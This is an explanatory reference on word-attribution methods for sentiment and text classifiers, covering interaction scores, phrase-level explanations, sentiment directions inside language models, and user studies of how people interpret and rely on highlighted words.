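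Comparisons between versions of one method give the inference some further support. Atanasova and colleagues found that BERT's scores matched human rationales better when they took the length of each token's vector instead of averaging its entries. Bastings and colleagues made the same choice with a slightly different gradient score, and it raised precision on planted cues in BERT from about 0.4 to 0.99. Averaging seems to discard useful information, which lowered the scores on both tests. So when two versions of a method explain the same well-behaved classifier and one matches human rationales much worse, that version may well be less faithful.

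### Four cases, and what a mismatch shows

Suppose a person marks "wonderful" in "The acting is wonderful!" as the reason for a positive label. One classifier relies only on the word "wonderful", and another relies only on the exclamation mark. Both call the review positive. An attribution method may put its longest bar on either token, which gives four cases:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
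| **Match** | The bar is on "wonderful", and the classifier relies on "wonderful" | The bar is on "wonderful", but the classifier relies on "!" |
| **Mismatch** | The bar is on "!", and the classifier relies on "!" | The bar is on "!", but the classifier relies on "wonderful" |

A developer can compare the bar with the person's mark to find which row applies, but not which column. To find the column, the developer could replace the exclamation mark with a full stop and run the classifier again, because only the classifier that relies on "!" would change its output.

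Experiments have produced at least three of these cases fairly clearly. Ferreira and colleagues' guided attention probably matched human words without being faithful. The length of BERT's gradient was faithful on Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens but did not match human words, since no person would mark those tokens. Basu and Chakraborty describe gradient scores that highlighted "a" instead of adjectives like "gorgeous". In all four cases they examined, the highlighted tokens preserved the prediction no better than random ones, so the scores neither matched human words nor were faithful. A faithful match is harder to demonstrate on natural reviews, where the classifier's reasons are unknown, but easy to build with an additive classifier like the one at the start of this reference.

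A mismatch shows that the argument's conclusion is false for that review, but it doesn't identify the cause. The classifier may be using a shortcut, the method may be inaccurate about which words the classifier uses, or the person may have left out a word that also supports the label. The method's success at finding planted cues in the same kind of model helps distinguish the first two explanations. If gradient length ranks an actor's name first in BERT, a shortcut is a serious possibility, because this method rarely missed a planted cue in BERT. The same ranking from gradient times input would be much weaker evidence of a shortcut.

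In either case, the developer can replace the name with another actor's and compare the classifier's outputs. Switching to a method with more sensible-looking attributions would be a mistake, since they may look better only because the new method misses the shortcut.

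## What one score per word leaves out

A bar chart of word scores can be perfectly faithful and still not show how the classifier combined the words. Reviewers often express opinions through combinations of words. "Not" reverses "bad", while "very" has no sentiment of its own but strengthens the word after it. "But" usually gives more weight to the clause after it than to the one before. The ironic remark "Just what the world needed, a fourth sequel" is a complaint, though none of its words are negative.

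### The interaction in "not bad"

The earlier "not bad" classifier gives −1 to "not" and −3 to "bad", so the phrase would get −4 if the words acted separately. It gets +1 instead, and the difference of 5 is the interaction:

f("not bad") − f("not") − f("bad") + f(no words) = 1 + 1 + 3 + 0 = +5

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) applies the same formula to two words in a longer text, keeping the other words the same in all four versions. The result is zero if neither word changes the other's effect.

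No pair of word scores can represent the +5 interaction, whichever formula produced them. Adding a constant and two word scores always gives an interaction of zero. If such a sum is used to approximate the classifier, its absolute errors on the four texts must total at least 5, so at least one error must be 1.25 or more. Shapley values of +1.5 and −0.5 are equally consistent with the earlier additive classifier, whose interaction is zero.

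Someone who knows the leave-one-out scores and the outputs for the full and empty texts can recover the interaction between two words. The scores here sum to 6, which is 5 more than the output of 1, and this excess is the interaction. The method doesn't work for longer texts, where the excess combines all the interactions and positive ones can cancel negative ones.

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a negative film review to illustrate why a method has to consider "not" together with other words, since "not" has no sentiment by itself. The paper's remedy is the Shapley value, which considers those combinations but then averages them into one number.

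### Scores for phrases

Scoring phrases as well as words is one way to capture how words combine. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) does this for LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, using a method called contextual decomposition. An LSTM multiplies numbers that depend on the current word by numbers that depend on earlier words, which is how "not" can change the effect of a later word.

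Contextual decomposition splits each of the network's vectors into two parts, β and γ. β comes only from the chosen phrase, and γ comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. When the network multiplies two quantities, the program expands the product, adds the terms that come only from the phrase to β and adds the rest to γ. Curved functions such as tanh don't split so neatly, so the program averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as a Shapley value does:

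share of y₁ in tanh(y₁ + y₂) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Multiplying the final β by the output layer's weights gives the phrase's score. For a negated phrase, the method can separately score the whole phrase, the negation and the negated words. Subtracting the last two scores from the first gives an interaction, as in the "not bad" calculation. When Murdoch and colleagues did this for phrases in SST, the interactions for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting". With leave-one-out, the interactions for the two groups overlapped around zero.

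Contextual decomposition also separated positive from negative phrases in some mixed texts where word scores did not. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while four other methods gave "favorite" a neutral or negative score. Murdoch and colleagues then looked at SST reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. One such review begins "It's easy to love Robin Tunney" but then complains about her choices. Adding up integrated gradients over the words of each positive phrase gave a negative total for 87% of these phrases. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74 and the best alternative 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the scores separated positive phrases from negative ones.

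These tests favor scores that match people's view of each phrase, so they measure something close to plausibility. A negative leave-one-out score for "favorite" could be correct, because deleting the word may make "used to be my favorite" sound less negative. Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a word, while contextual decomposition estimates what "my favorite" contributes apart from its surroundings, and a developer might want to know either.

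A long review has thousands of possible phrases, and someone has to choose which to display. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) automated this choice in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* and extended the method to other kinds of network. Their program starts with single words and repeatedly adds a neighbouring word to the most promising groups, ranking the additions by how much they change the group's score. For "not very good", the resulting tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the whole phrase negative.

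The tree can help locate an error. In one sentence that an LSTM wrongly called positive, the program gave the right sentiment to both "a great ensemble cast" and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The score became positive only when the tree joined the two phrases. Scores for single words would not have shown where this happened. However, the tree builds groups only from neighbouring words, so it can't pair "not" with a distant word without including everything in between.

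### A rule instead of a score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, drop scores altogether. An anchor is a set of words that nearly always secures the prediction. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" together with "bad". To test a candidate anchor A, the program keeps its words in place, replaces other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, and measures

precision(A) = share of the altered texts that get the original label

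Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule and adds words until the rule reaches this precision. It gives priority to rules that apply to more texts.

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" responds to a problem with LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. LIME gave "not" a positive score in a "not bad" sentence, which might lead someone to expect "not" to count as praise elsewhere. In a "not good" sentence, however, "not" has a negative effect. The anchor for the first sentence avoids this mistake because it applies only when both "not" and "bad" are present.

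An anchor can still mislead in other ways. The altered texts keep "not" and "bad" in their original positions, so the measured precision doesn't cover "bad and not even funny", which contains both words. An anchor can also omit an important cue. If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for a positive label, "wonderful" alone is a valid anchor, but it doesn't show readers that "superb" would also be enough. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of anchors for text, warns that methods of this kind may lack theoretical guarantees and that their behaviour on simple models is often unknown.

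### Scores for pairs and for sentences

Shapley interaction indices add scores for pairs of words, or for larger groups, to the scores for single words. With Dhamdhere and colleagues' index for words and pairs, a word's score is its effect on an empty text. A pair's score is its interaction, averaged over the sets of words that could come before both members in a random order. For "not bad", this gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +5 for the pair. These scores sum to the output of +1 and can be used to reconstruct all four outputs.

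With more than two words, there is no agreed way to divide the credit. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when three particular words are all present. Dhamdhere and colleagues' index gives each of the three pairs ⅓. The older Shapley interaction index gives each pair ½, so the pairs' scores alone sum to 1.5. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) lists three competing definitions, each with its own desirable properties, and treats the choice among them as an open question.

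The choice of definition affects which scores rank highest. *Faith-Shap* (2022), which proposes the third definition, scores a film review that a classifier gave only a 0.026 probability of being positive. Its index and the one from Dhamdhere and colleagues both rank "headache" with "instead" as the top pair, at +0.252 and +0.268. But eight of the ten highest scores in the Faith-Shap index belong to single words, while all ten in the other index belong to pairs. The Faith-Shap index scores "headache" and "instead" as strongly negative on their own, and the pair's score is positive because their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, not because the words express praise together. The probability was already near zero, so it may have had little room to fall further.

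The number of token pairs also grows quickly, from 171 in a 19-token sentence to 15,931 in a 179-token review. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) finds that in language models the average interaction between two tokens weakens with distance, so a program might reasonably skip distant pairs. It would then miss some of the effects of "but", which can connect words at opposite ends of a sentence.

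Another option is to score whole sentences instead of words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) do this with SHAP in *More Than Words*, removing one or more sentences at a time. A review with eight sentences has only 256 possible subsets of sentences, so the program can try them all and avoid sampling error. "The acting is not bad" gets one score, which includes the effect of the negation without showing it. "The plot is thin but the acting is not bad" also gets one score, which hides the contrast between its clauses.

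Scoring sentences instead of words can make attributions more stable. Zafar and colleagues trained BERT twice on IMDb reviews from different random starting points and compared the top quarter of the sentences, and of the tokens, in each review. The two models had the same top sentences in 53% of reviews but never the same top tokens. Chance can't explain the figure for sentences, since two random choices of two sentences out of eight would match only 4% of the time. Zafar and colleagues also compared trained with untrained networks, and they count it as another advantage of sentences that the top sentences didn't overlap in 49% of reviews. But chance alone would give no overlap 54% of the time in an eight-sentence review. The gain in stability also depends on the texts. For Wikipedia articles that were either neutral or promotional, tokens were more stable than sentences across the two training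 runs.

### Both cues or either one

Two words can have equal scores because the classifier needs both or because it needs only one. If an output is 1 when the rule holds and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are the same in both cases:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue present | 0 | 0 |
| One cue present | 1 | 0 |
| Both cues present | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each cue | ½ | ½ |
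| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

Leave-one-out would distinguish the two here, but only by giving both redundant cues zero.

Delaunay tested whether interactions could recover such rules from real models. The texts were routine medical notes with planted code words such as "saffron", and each model was instructed to classify a note as urgent if it contained the right code words. For notes where the model had followed the instruction, Delaunay calculated the interactions among the five words with the highest scores. The table shows how often this identified both the cues and the type of rule, with results pooled over six models.

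| Rule | Using probabilities | Using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two cues | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three cues | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two cues | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 1, which helps with interchangeable cues, but they also magnify trivial differences near 0. When a rule needs both cues and one is missing, the probability of "urgent" might be 0.001 in one text and 0.0001 in another. In log-odds that difference is 2.3, large enough to be mistaken for the effect of an unrelated word.

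Delaunay also asked four other models to predict one small model's decisions on 55 notes without seeing the instruction. Ten of the notes contained only one of two required cues. Given word scores alone, Google's Gemma4-31B got all ten wrong. When Delaunay added the signs of the interactions, the model got all ten right, and its accuracy on the full set rose from 80% to 98%. A second model improved from 80% to 96%, but the other two barely changed.

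Rules with code words are much simpler than sentiment. Delaunay measured how well a sum of word scores fitted the model's outputs on incomplete natural texts, in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The median fit accounted for only 3% of the variation in probability and 33% in log-odds, so most of the model's behaviour on those texts was not additive on either scale.

### Where language models keep sentiment

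All the methods so far, except contextual decomposition and its successor, treat the classifier as a function from texts to outputs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens between the text and the output in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that are very small by current standards.

At each layer, these models hold a vector for every token. The researchers looked for a direction in this vector space that tracks sentiment, with positive words towards one end and negative words towards the other. They collected the vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in short template reviews, such as one calling a film "incredible" or "horrible". The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one. The most elaborate adjusts a direction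 until swapping the vectors' values along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical, and close to 0 with a random direction.

The direction also worked on ordinary web text, where it matched GPT-4's positive or negative labels for 78% to 89% of tokens with extreme values, depending on the method. People gave those labels only a cursory check.

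In "You never fail. Don't doubt it.", the vectors for "fail" and "doubt" start out negative and become positive after several layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 negated words, and 78% to 100% of them changed sign between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method. By the tenth layer, then, the vector at "doubt" represents "doubt" together with the "don't" in front of it, so a high score for that vector would not be a score for the word alone.

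A direction can track sentiment without the model using it, so the researchers also tested whether changing the model's values along the direction changed its answers. They took 460 pairs of SST phrases with opposite sentiment and the same number of tokens. While Pythia processed one phrase, they replaced its values along the direction in a single layer with those from the other phrase. With the direction from the most elaborate method, this reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 12% to 17% for the four simpler methods. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the elaborate method could overfit, but its direction came from the template reviews, not from SST.

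### Sentiment at commas and names

The models also gathered sentiment at tokens that express none, such as commas, full stops and names, and later read it from those tokens. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, and it is the hardest finding to reconcile with word scores. In the template reviews, GPT-2 copied sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", then used all three positions to choose the next word.

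A harder task used stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and asked how one of them would feel about an invitation. Parts of Pythia attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and passed the information on to the next mention of "John". Replacing the information at the words before the commas with its opposite, while leaving the commas alone, weakened the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Replacing it only at the commas weakened the preference by 37%. In a version with full stops, the effect of the punctuation relative to the preceding words grew with distance, from 0.29 times when the next sentence followed immediately to 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

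The researchers then used SST reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly. They removed information from the vectors at every layer and measured how this changed accuracy and the model's preference for the right label.

| Information removed | Accuracy | Fall in preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none |
| Random directions, all tokens | above 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 71% |
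| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Everything specific to the text, commas only | 81% | 17% |

Since guessing would give 50%, removing the direction everywhere eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance, and removing it at commas eliminated 36%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas. That is true for accuracy, but measured by the fall in preference, the share is only a quarter, which is still large for a punctuation mark. The model also kept 29% of its preference without the direction, so some of the evidence must affect the output in other ways.

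### Tracing a prediction back to words

These results mean that "Which token mattered?" can have two correct answers. Deleting "hates" from "John hates parties," also changes the vector at the comma, so the leave-one-out score for "hates" includes any effect it has through the comma. Attention weights from a late layer show where the model reads the information, so they may highlight the comma. A high weight on punctuation doesn't necessarily mean that the weight is noise or that the model is responding to the punctuation itself.

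Deleting the comma from the text also doesn't test whether the model stores sentiment there, because the model might gather the same information at the next token instead. Tigges and colleagues had to freeze the attention patterns in the party stories for a similar reason. Otherwise, the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas.

BERT classifiers are an extreme case because their output layer uses only the vector for the marker at the start of the text. An attribution that stopped at the last layer would therefore assign the entire score to a symbol that appears in every review. To trace the prediction back to words, a method has to follow the information through all the earlier layers, where the words have changed each other's vectors. One score per word shows where information entered the model, but not what the model did with it.

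### What word scores are good for

Most of this is no objection to word scores if people read them only as measures of how the output depends on the words in this text. A leave-one-out score of +2 for "bad" correctly predicts the effect of deleting "bad", whether the model stores sentiment at commas or elsewhere. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend attributions in these terms, saying that attributions don't reveal a network's logic but can show whether it bases a prediction on words associated with a race, gender or religion.

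Delaunay's experiment supports this defence too. Planted cues made up 97% to 99% of the words that Shapley scores ranked highest when any one of two or three cues was enough, and 96% to 97% when two cues were both necessary. The top-ranked words were almost all the right ones, even though the scores could not be used to distinguish the rules. A developer looking for a shortcut in a classifier may need only those words.

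Adding interactions describes more fully how the output depends on the input, but it still doesn't explain the classifier's reasoning. One classifier might have memorised "not bad" as a fixed phrase, while another reverses any negative word that follows "not". Both could produce the same four outputs, and so the same word scores, +5 and anchor. To tell them apart, you would have to test another phrase, such as "not dull", or look inside the network.

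After calculating leave-one-out scores, a developer needs only one more run, with both words deleted, to measure how a suspicious pair interacts in the full review. This check can fail when words are redundant. When Delaunay used a similar check on the planted rules, it identified at least 79% of those with two cues but no more than 20% of those with three interchangeable cues, probably because the third cue still triggered the answer after the other two were deleted.

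## What readers conclude from attribution bars

Readers' expectations partly shape what they see in attribution bars. A word's length, and sometimes its sentiment, influences how important readers think it was to the classifier, even though the display already shows the score. Highlighted words help readers guess which label a classifier gave the text they are reading, but there is little evidence that they help readers guess its labels for new texts. People also tend to follow a classifier's advice more often when it comes with highlights, including when the advice is wrong.

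### Judging importance from a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave 50 online workers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded a darker red for higher scores. For each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one word had been to the model. The workers believed that the colours explained a sentiment classifier, but the researchers had drawn the scores at random. "Amazing" was therefore no more likely to be dark red than "the", which separated the effect of the colour from the effect of the word.

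The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the ratings when the others stayed the same. Colour had the largest effect. Changing the shade from palest to darkest moved the ratings by about ten units on the statistical model's scale, while word length and sentiment each moved them by roughly one unit or less.

At the same shade, longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than neutral ones. Their explanation is that people replace a hard question, which words mattered to the model, with an easier one, which words would matter to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important.

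The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again with random scores. They then ran an English study with 60 new people, using integrated gradients from a real sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors besides the score itself had a statistically significant effect with coloured words.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
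|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |

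Only word length had an effect in every study. The evidence for sentiment is weaker because its effect did not reappear in the study that used integrated gradients. But that study had 3,000 ratings of coloured words, compared with about 7,400 in the first, and integrated gradients often give emotive words high scores, which makes the influence of a word's sentiment hard to separate from that of its score.

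Schuff and colleagues call these effects misinterpretations. That is clearly right for word length but less clear for the full stop, because a reader who knows how often attribution methods disagree has some reason to doubt a score that looks absurd. Some absurd-looking scores are correct, however. Herrewijnen and colleagues' classifiers did depend on the planted punctuation, and a reader who discounted its score would have missed the problem.

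### Bars instead of colour

In the integrated-gradients study, each person saw 50 sentences with coloured words, 50 with bars and 50 with adjusted colours. The bars were equally wide for all words and had a fixed top and bottom, so people no longer saw long words as more important because of their size.

Most of the other effects remained when the scores were shown as bars. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging each score relative to the others in the sentence, but a score's rank still influenced the ratings. The study can't show whether bars reduce the influence of a word's sentiment, because it found no such influence with ordinary colours either.

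The researchers adjusted the colours by using their first study to lighten words that people would probably overrate and darken those they would underrate. This removed the drift in ratings as people saw more sentences, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Bars are therefore better for displaying word scores, though they fix only one known bias.

### Guessing the label from the highlights

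Reading a score correctly is of limited use unless it helps the reader understand the classifier. One way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the classifier's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In a forward test, the person predicts the model's output for a text. In a counterfactual test, the person sees a text and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version.

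The best-known results for film reviews come from two experiments on networks that are now old. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used the reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had marked and a small neural network that labelled 83% of them correctly. Online workers saw a review with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, knowing that it could be wrong. They made 8,100 guesses. The table shows how often they guessed correctly with ten highlighted words.

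| Source of highlighted words | Correctly labelled positive | Correctly labelled negative | Wrongly labelled positive | Wrongly labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2% | 48.4% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 90.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 93.2% | 91.6% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Gradient | 94.0% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 72.9% |

Across all reviews, accuracy was 52% with random words and 85% to 87% with these three methods. Each figure comes from 1,620 guesses, so chance can't explain the gap between random words and the attribution methods, but it could easily explain the gaps between the methods.

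The last two columns are the most informative, because a worker who simply judged the review would usually guess wrong there. Workers did worse when Nguyen replaced some of the gradient's words with random ones. With eight of the ten replaced, accuracy on reviews wrongly labelled negative fell from 73% to 52%. Workers also guessed correctly more often when the highlights were more faithful, as measured by deleting the words. The correlations were 0.29 and 0.37 for the two kinds of error, and about 0.15 when the network was right.

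Highlights misled workers when the network's cues made no sense to people. For one review that the network wrongly classified as positive, the ten highlighted words included "unhappy", "hair", "quentin" and "clint". The network had learned from its training reviews to associate the two names with praise, but most workers guessed "negative".

The workers could have succeeded without understanding the network. The highlighted words were those that supported the network's label, so a reader could often infer the label from them. Nguyen gives the example of a negative review that calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive before complaining about the film. The network labeled it positive, and the highlights included "funniest" and "hilarious". A reader can guess "positive" from those two words without learning how the network would label another review.

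### Predicting labels for new reviews

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid this problem. They trained a recurrent network on short film-review excerpts and tested 32 students, all with some background in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 excerpts with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for new excerpts. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and repeated their predictions. Any improvement should come from the explanations. The network's correct and incorrect labels were equally common, so students could not do well just by judging sentiment.

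Before seeing explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time across the forward and counterfactual tests. LIME scores raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.6 to +10.6. Anchors raised it by 1.7 points, and a combination of four methods raised it the most, by 3.8. None of these gains was statistically significant. There were only about four completed tests for each combination of method and dataset, so LIME may have given no help or quite a lot. On tabular personal data used to predict income, LIME did help, by 11.3 points with an interval from 2.4 to 20.1.

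In one counterfactual item, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An automatic edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the label became negative. LIME had given all three original words tiny scores, so its explanation gave readers no reason to expect that replacing them would change the label. Readers who had seen explanations from the various methods gave 13 answers to this item, and only 7 were right.

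The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's output. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, but higher ratings were not clearly associated with better predictions. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Developers may therefore learn little about how helpful the bars are by asking users.

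Perfectly faithful highlights might not be enough either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people, using made-up line graphs so that participants had no prior sense of what should matter. A simulated classifier labelled each graph by whether one hidden section contained a peak or a valley, and the researchers controlled how much of the highlighted area fell on that section. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback before the test.

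| Share of highlight in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Even with perfect highlights, many people stayed near that level, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern the classifier used. The highlights showed them where to look but not what pattern to look for, and an attribution bar on "not" has the same limitation.

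### Highlighted words or written reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these explanations with attributions turned into sentences, such as a statement that a particular token was the most important. The study used questions about a passage instead of sentiment classification, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions instead of people. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how much the explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

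| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The results for single tokens are indistinguishable from zero. If an explanation changed whether the prediction was right for 10% of the pairs, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 2 points either way. The gains for sentences and step-by-step reasoning are far too large to be due to chance.

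But the reasoning may have helped mainly by supplying facts about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gave an average gain of 18.2 points, so about three quarters of its benefit did not depend on it coming from the model being predicted. In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention this office. Such hints would be less useful for a review, where the predictor can already judge the sentiment. The near-zero result for tokens may also be less relevant to sentiment, because a single word like "dull" reveals much more about a label than one word from an encyclopedia passage does about an answer.

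### Following a classifier's advice

Most users want to make a good decision rather than predict the classifier's output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the sentiment of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews with advice from a RoBERTa classifier. The researchers chose reviews on which the classifier was 84% accurate, about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the classifier's label and confidence, while others also saw the words LIME ranked highest for that label. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers.

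On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Showing people the classifier's label and confidence raised this to 89%, better than either the people or the classifier alone. Highlighting words as well gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). The highlights made no significant difference on the book reviews either (p = 0.22).

This average combines two opposite effects. Highlights for the predicted label generally made people more accurate when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews but raised it by 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less. Participants got feedback after every review, and 30% of those with book reviews said they mostly ignored the advice, compared with 23% of those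 with beer reviews.

Neither effect on wrong advice is well established, though. An accuracy of 84% on 50 reviews leaves only eight mistakes, and everyone judged the same eight. A 5% improvement is less than half a review per person, and a different set of eight mistakes might have reversed the result.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed the data and estimated that highlights for the predicted label changed overall accuracy by −1 point on the beer reviews (95% interval −2 to 0) and +1 on the book reviews (0 to +2). They argue that this was predictable, because people judging sentiment already use most of the information the highlights could point to. They also found a 10-point gain from LIME highlights when people had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task people do poorly without help.

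### Unearned trust or a useful warning

These results can support the view that people may trust a classifier more than they should when its attribution bars match their own sense of which words matter. They can also support the opposite view, that people who expect such a match may notice when the classifier relies on an odd word and become suspicious.

The fake-review experiment offers some of the best evidence for unearned trust. Highlighting random words, which carry no information about the classifier's reasons, improved people's accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), almost as much as LIME's highlights did. A likely explanation is that highlights of any kind made people follow the system's advice more often, which helped because the system was much better at the task than they were. In earlier experiments of this type that Bansal and colleagues review, people alone were right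 51% to 55% of the time and the systems 86% to 87%. If the system had been less accurate than people, the same trust would have lowered their accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights chosen by one of the researchers, who picked a short, convincing phrase for each label without using the classifier's word scores. Participants saw the phrase for the predicted label, plus the one for the other label when the classifier's confidence was low. These phrases revealed no more about the classifier than LIME highlights shown in the same way, but more participants found them useful (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews, and 50% compared with 40% on the book reviews). Accuracy did not improve significantly on either set.

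The evidence that highlights can warn readers of a network's errors comes mainly from Nguyen's workers, who recognised most of the errors from the highlights. But they were trying to identify the network's label, and the same words could mislead someone who wants the correct one. In the Steve Martin review, "funniest" and "hilarious" are faithful highlights and look like good reasons for a positive verdict, so they help a reader predict the error but may also persuade a hurried reader to repeat it. Bansal and colleagues found a partial remedy in highlighting words for both labels, which made people less likely to accept low-confidence advice but did not make them more accurate overall.

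Unless prompted, few people seem to use highlights to check a classifier. In a sample of written answers from Bansal and colleagues' study, 17 participants, about 5% of those who had seen explanations, described doing so. One wrote that the system "focuses on the wrong points at times" and that this had made them cautious. Nearly twice as many used the highlights to read faster, which may make them more likely to miss evidence that isn't highlighted.

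Readers can also be wrong to distrust a classifier because an attribution bar looks odd. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers on Amazon product reviews and looked for predictive words that people would find odd. One was "fit", which predicted a negative label in reviews of car products. People rarely mention that a part fits and often complain when it doesn't, so the pattern also holds in new reviews. Removing "fit" from the classifier because its bar looked wrong would probably make the classifier worse.

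In an experiment with 300 people, Qu and colleagues tested several ways to explain such words. A chart of how often a word appeared in positive and negative training reviews was enough for people to identify the label it predicted, but they did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy on its own. They did best when they also saw example reviews or common phrases containing the word, which helped them work out why it was predictive. Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, had a similar complaint about highlighted words, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".
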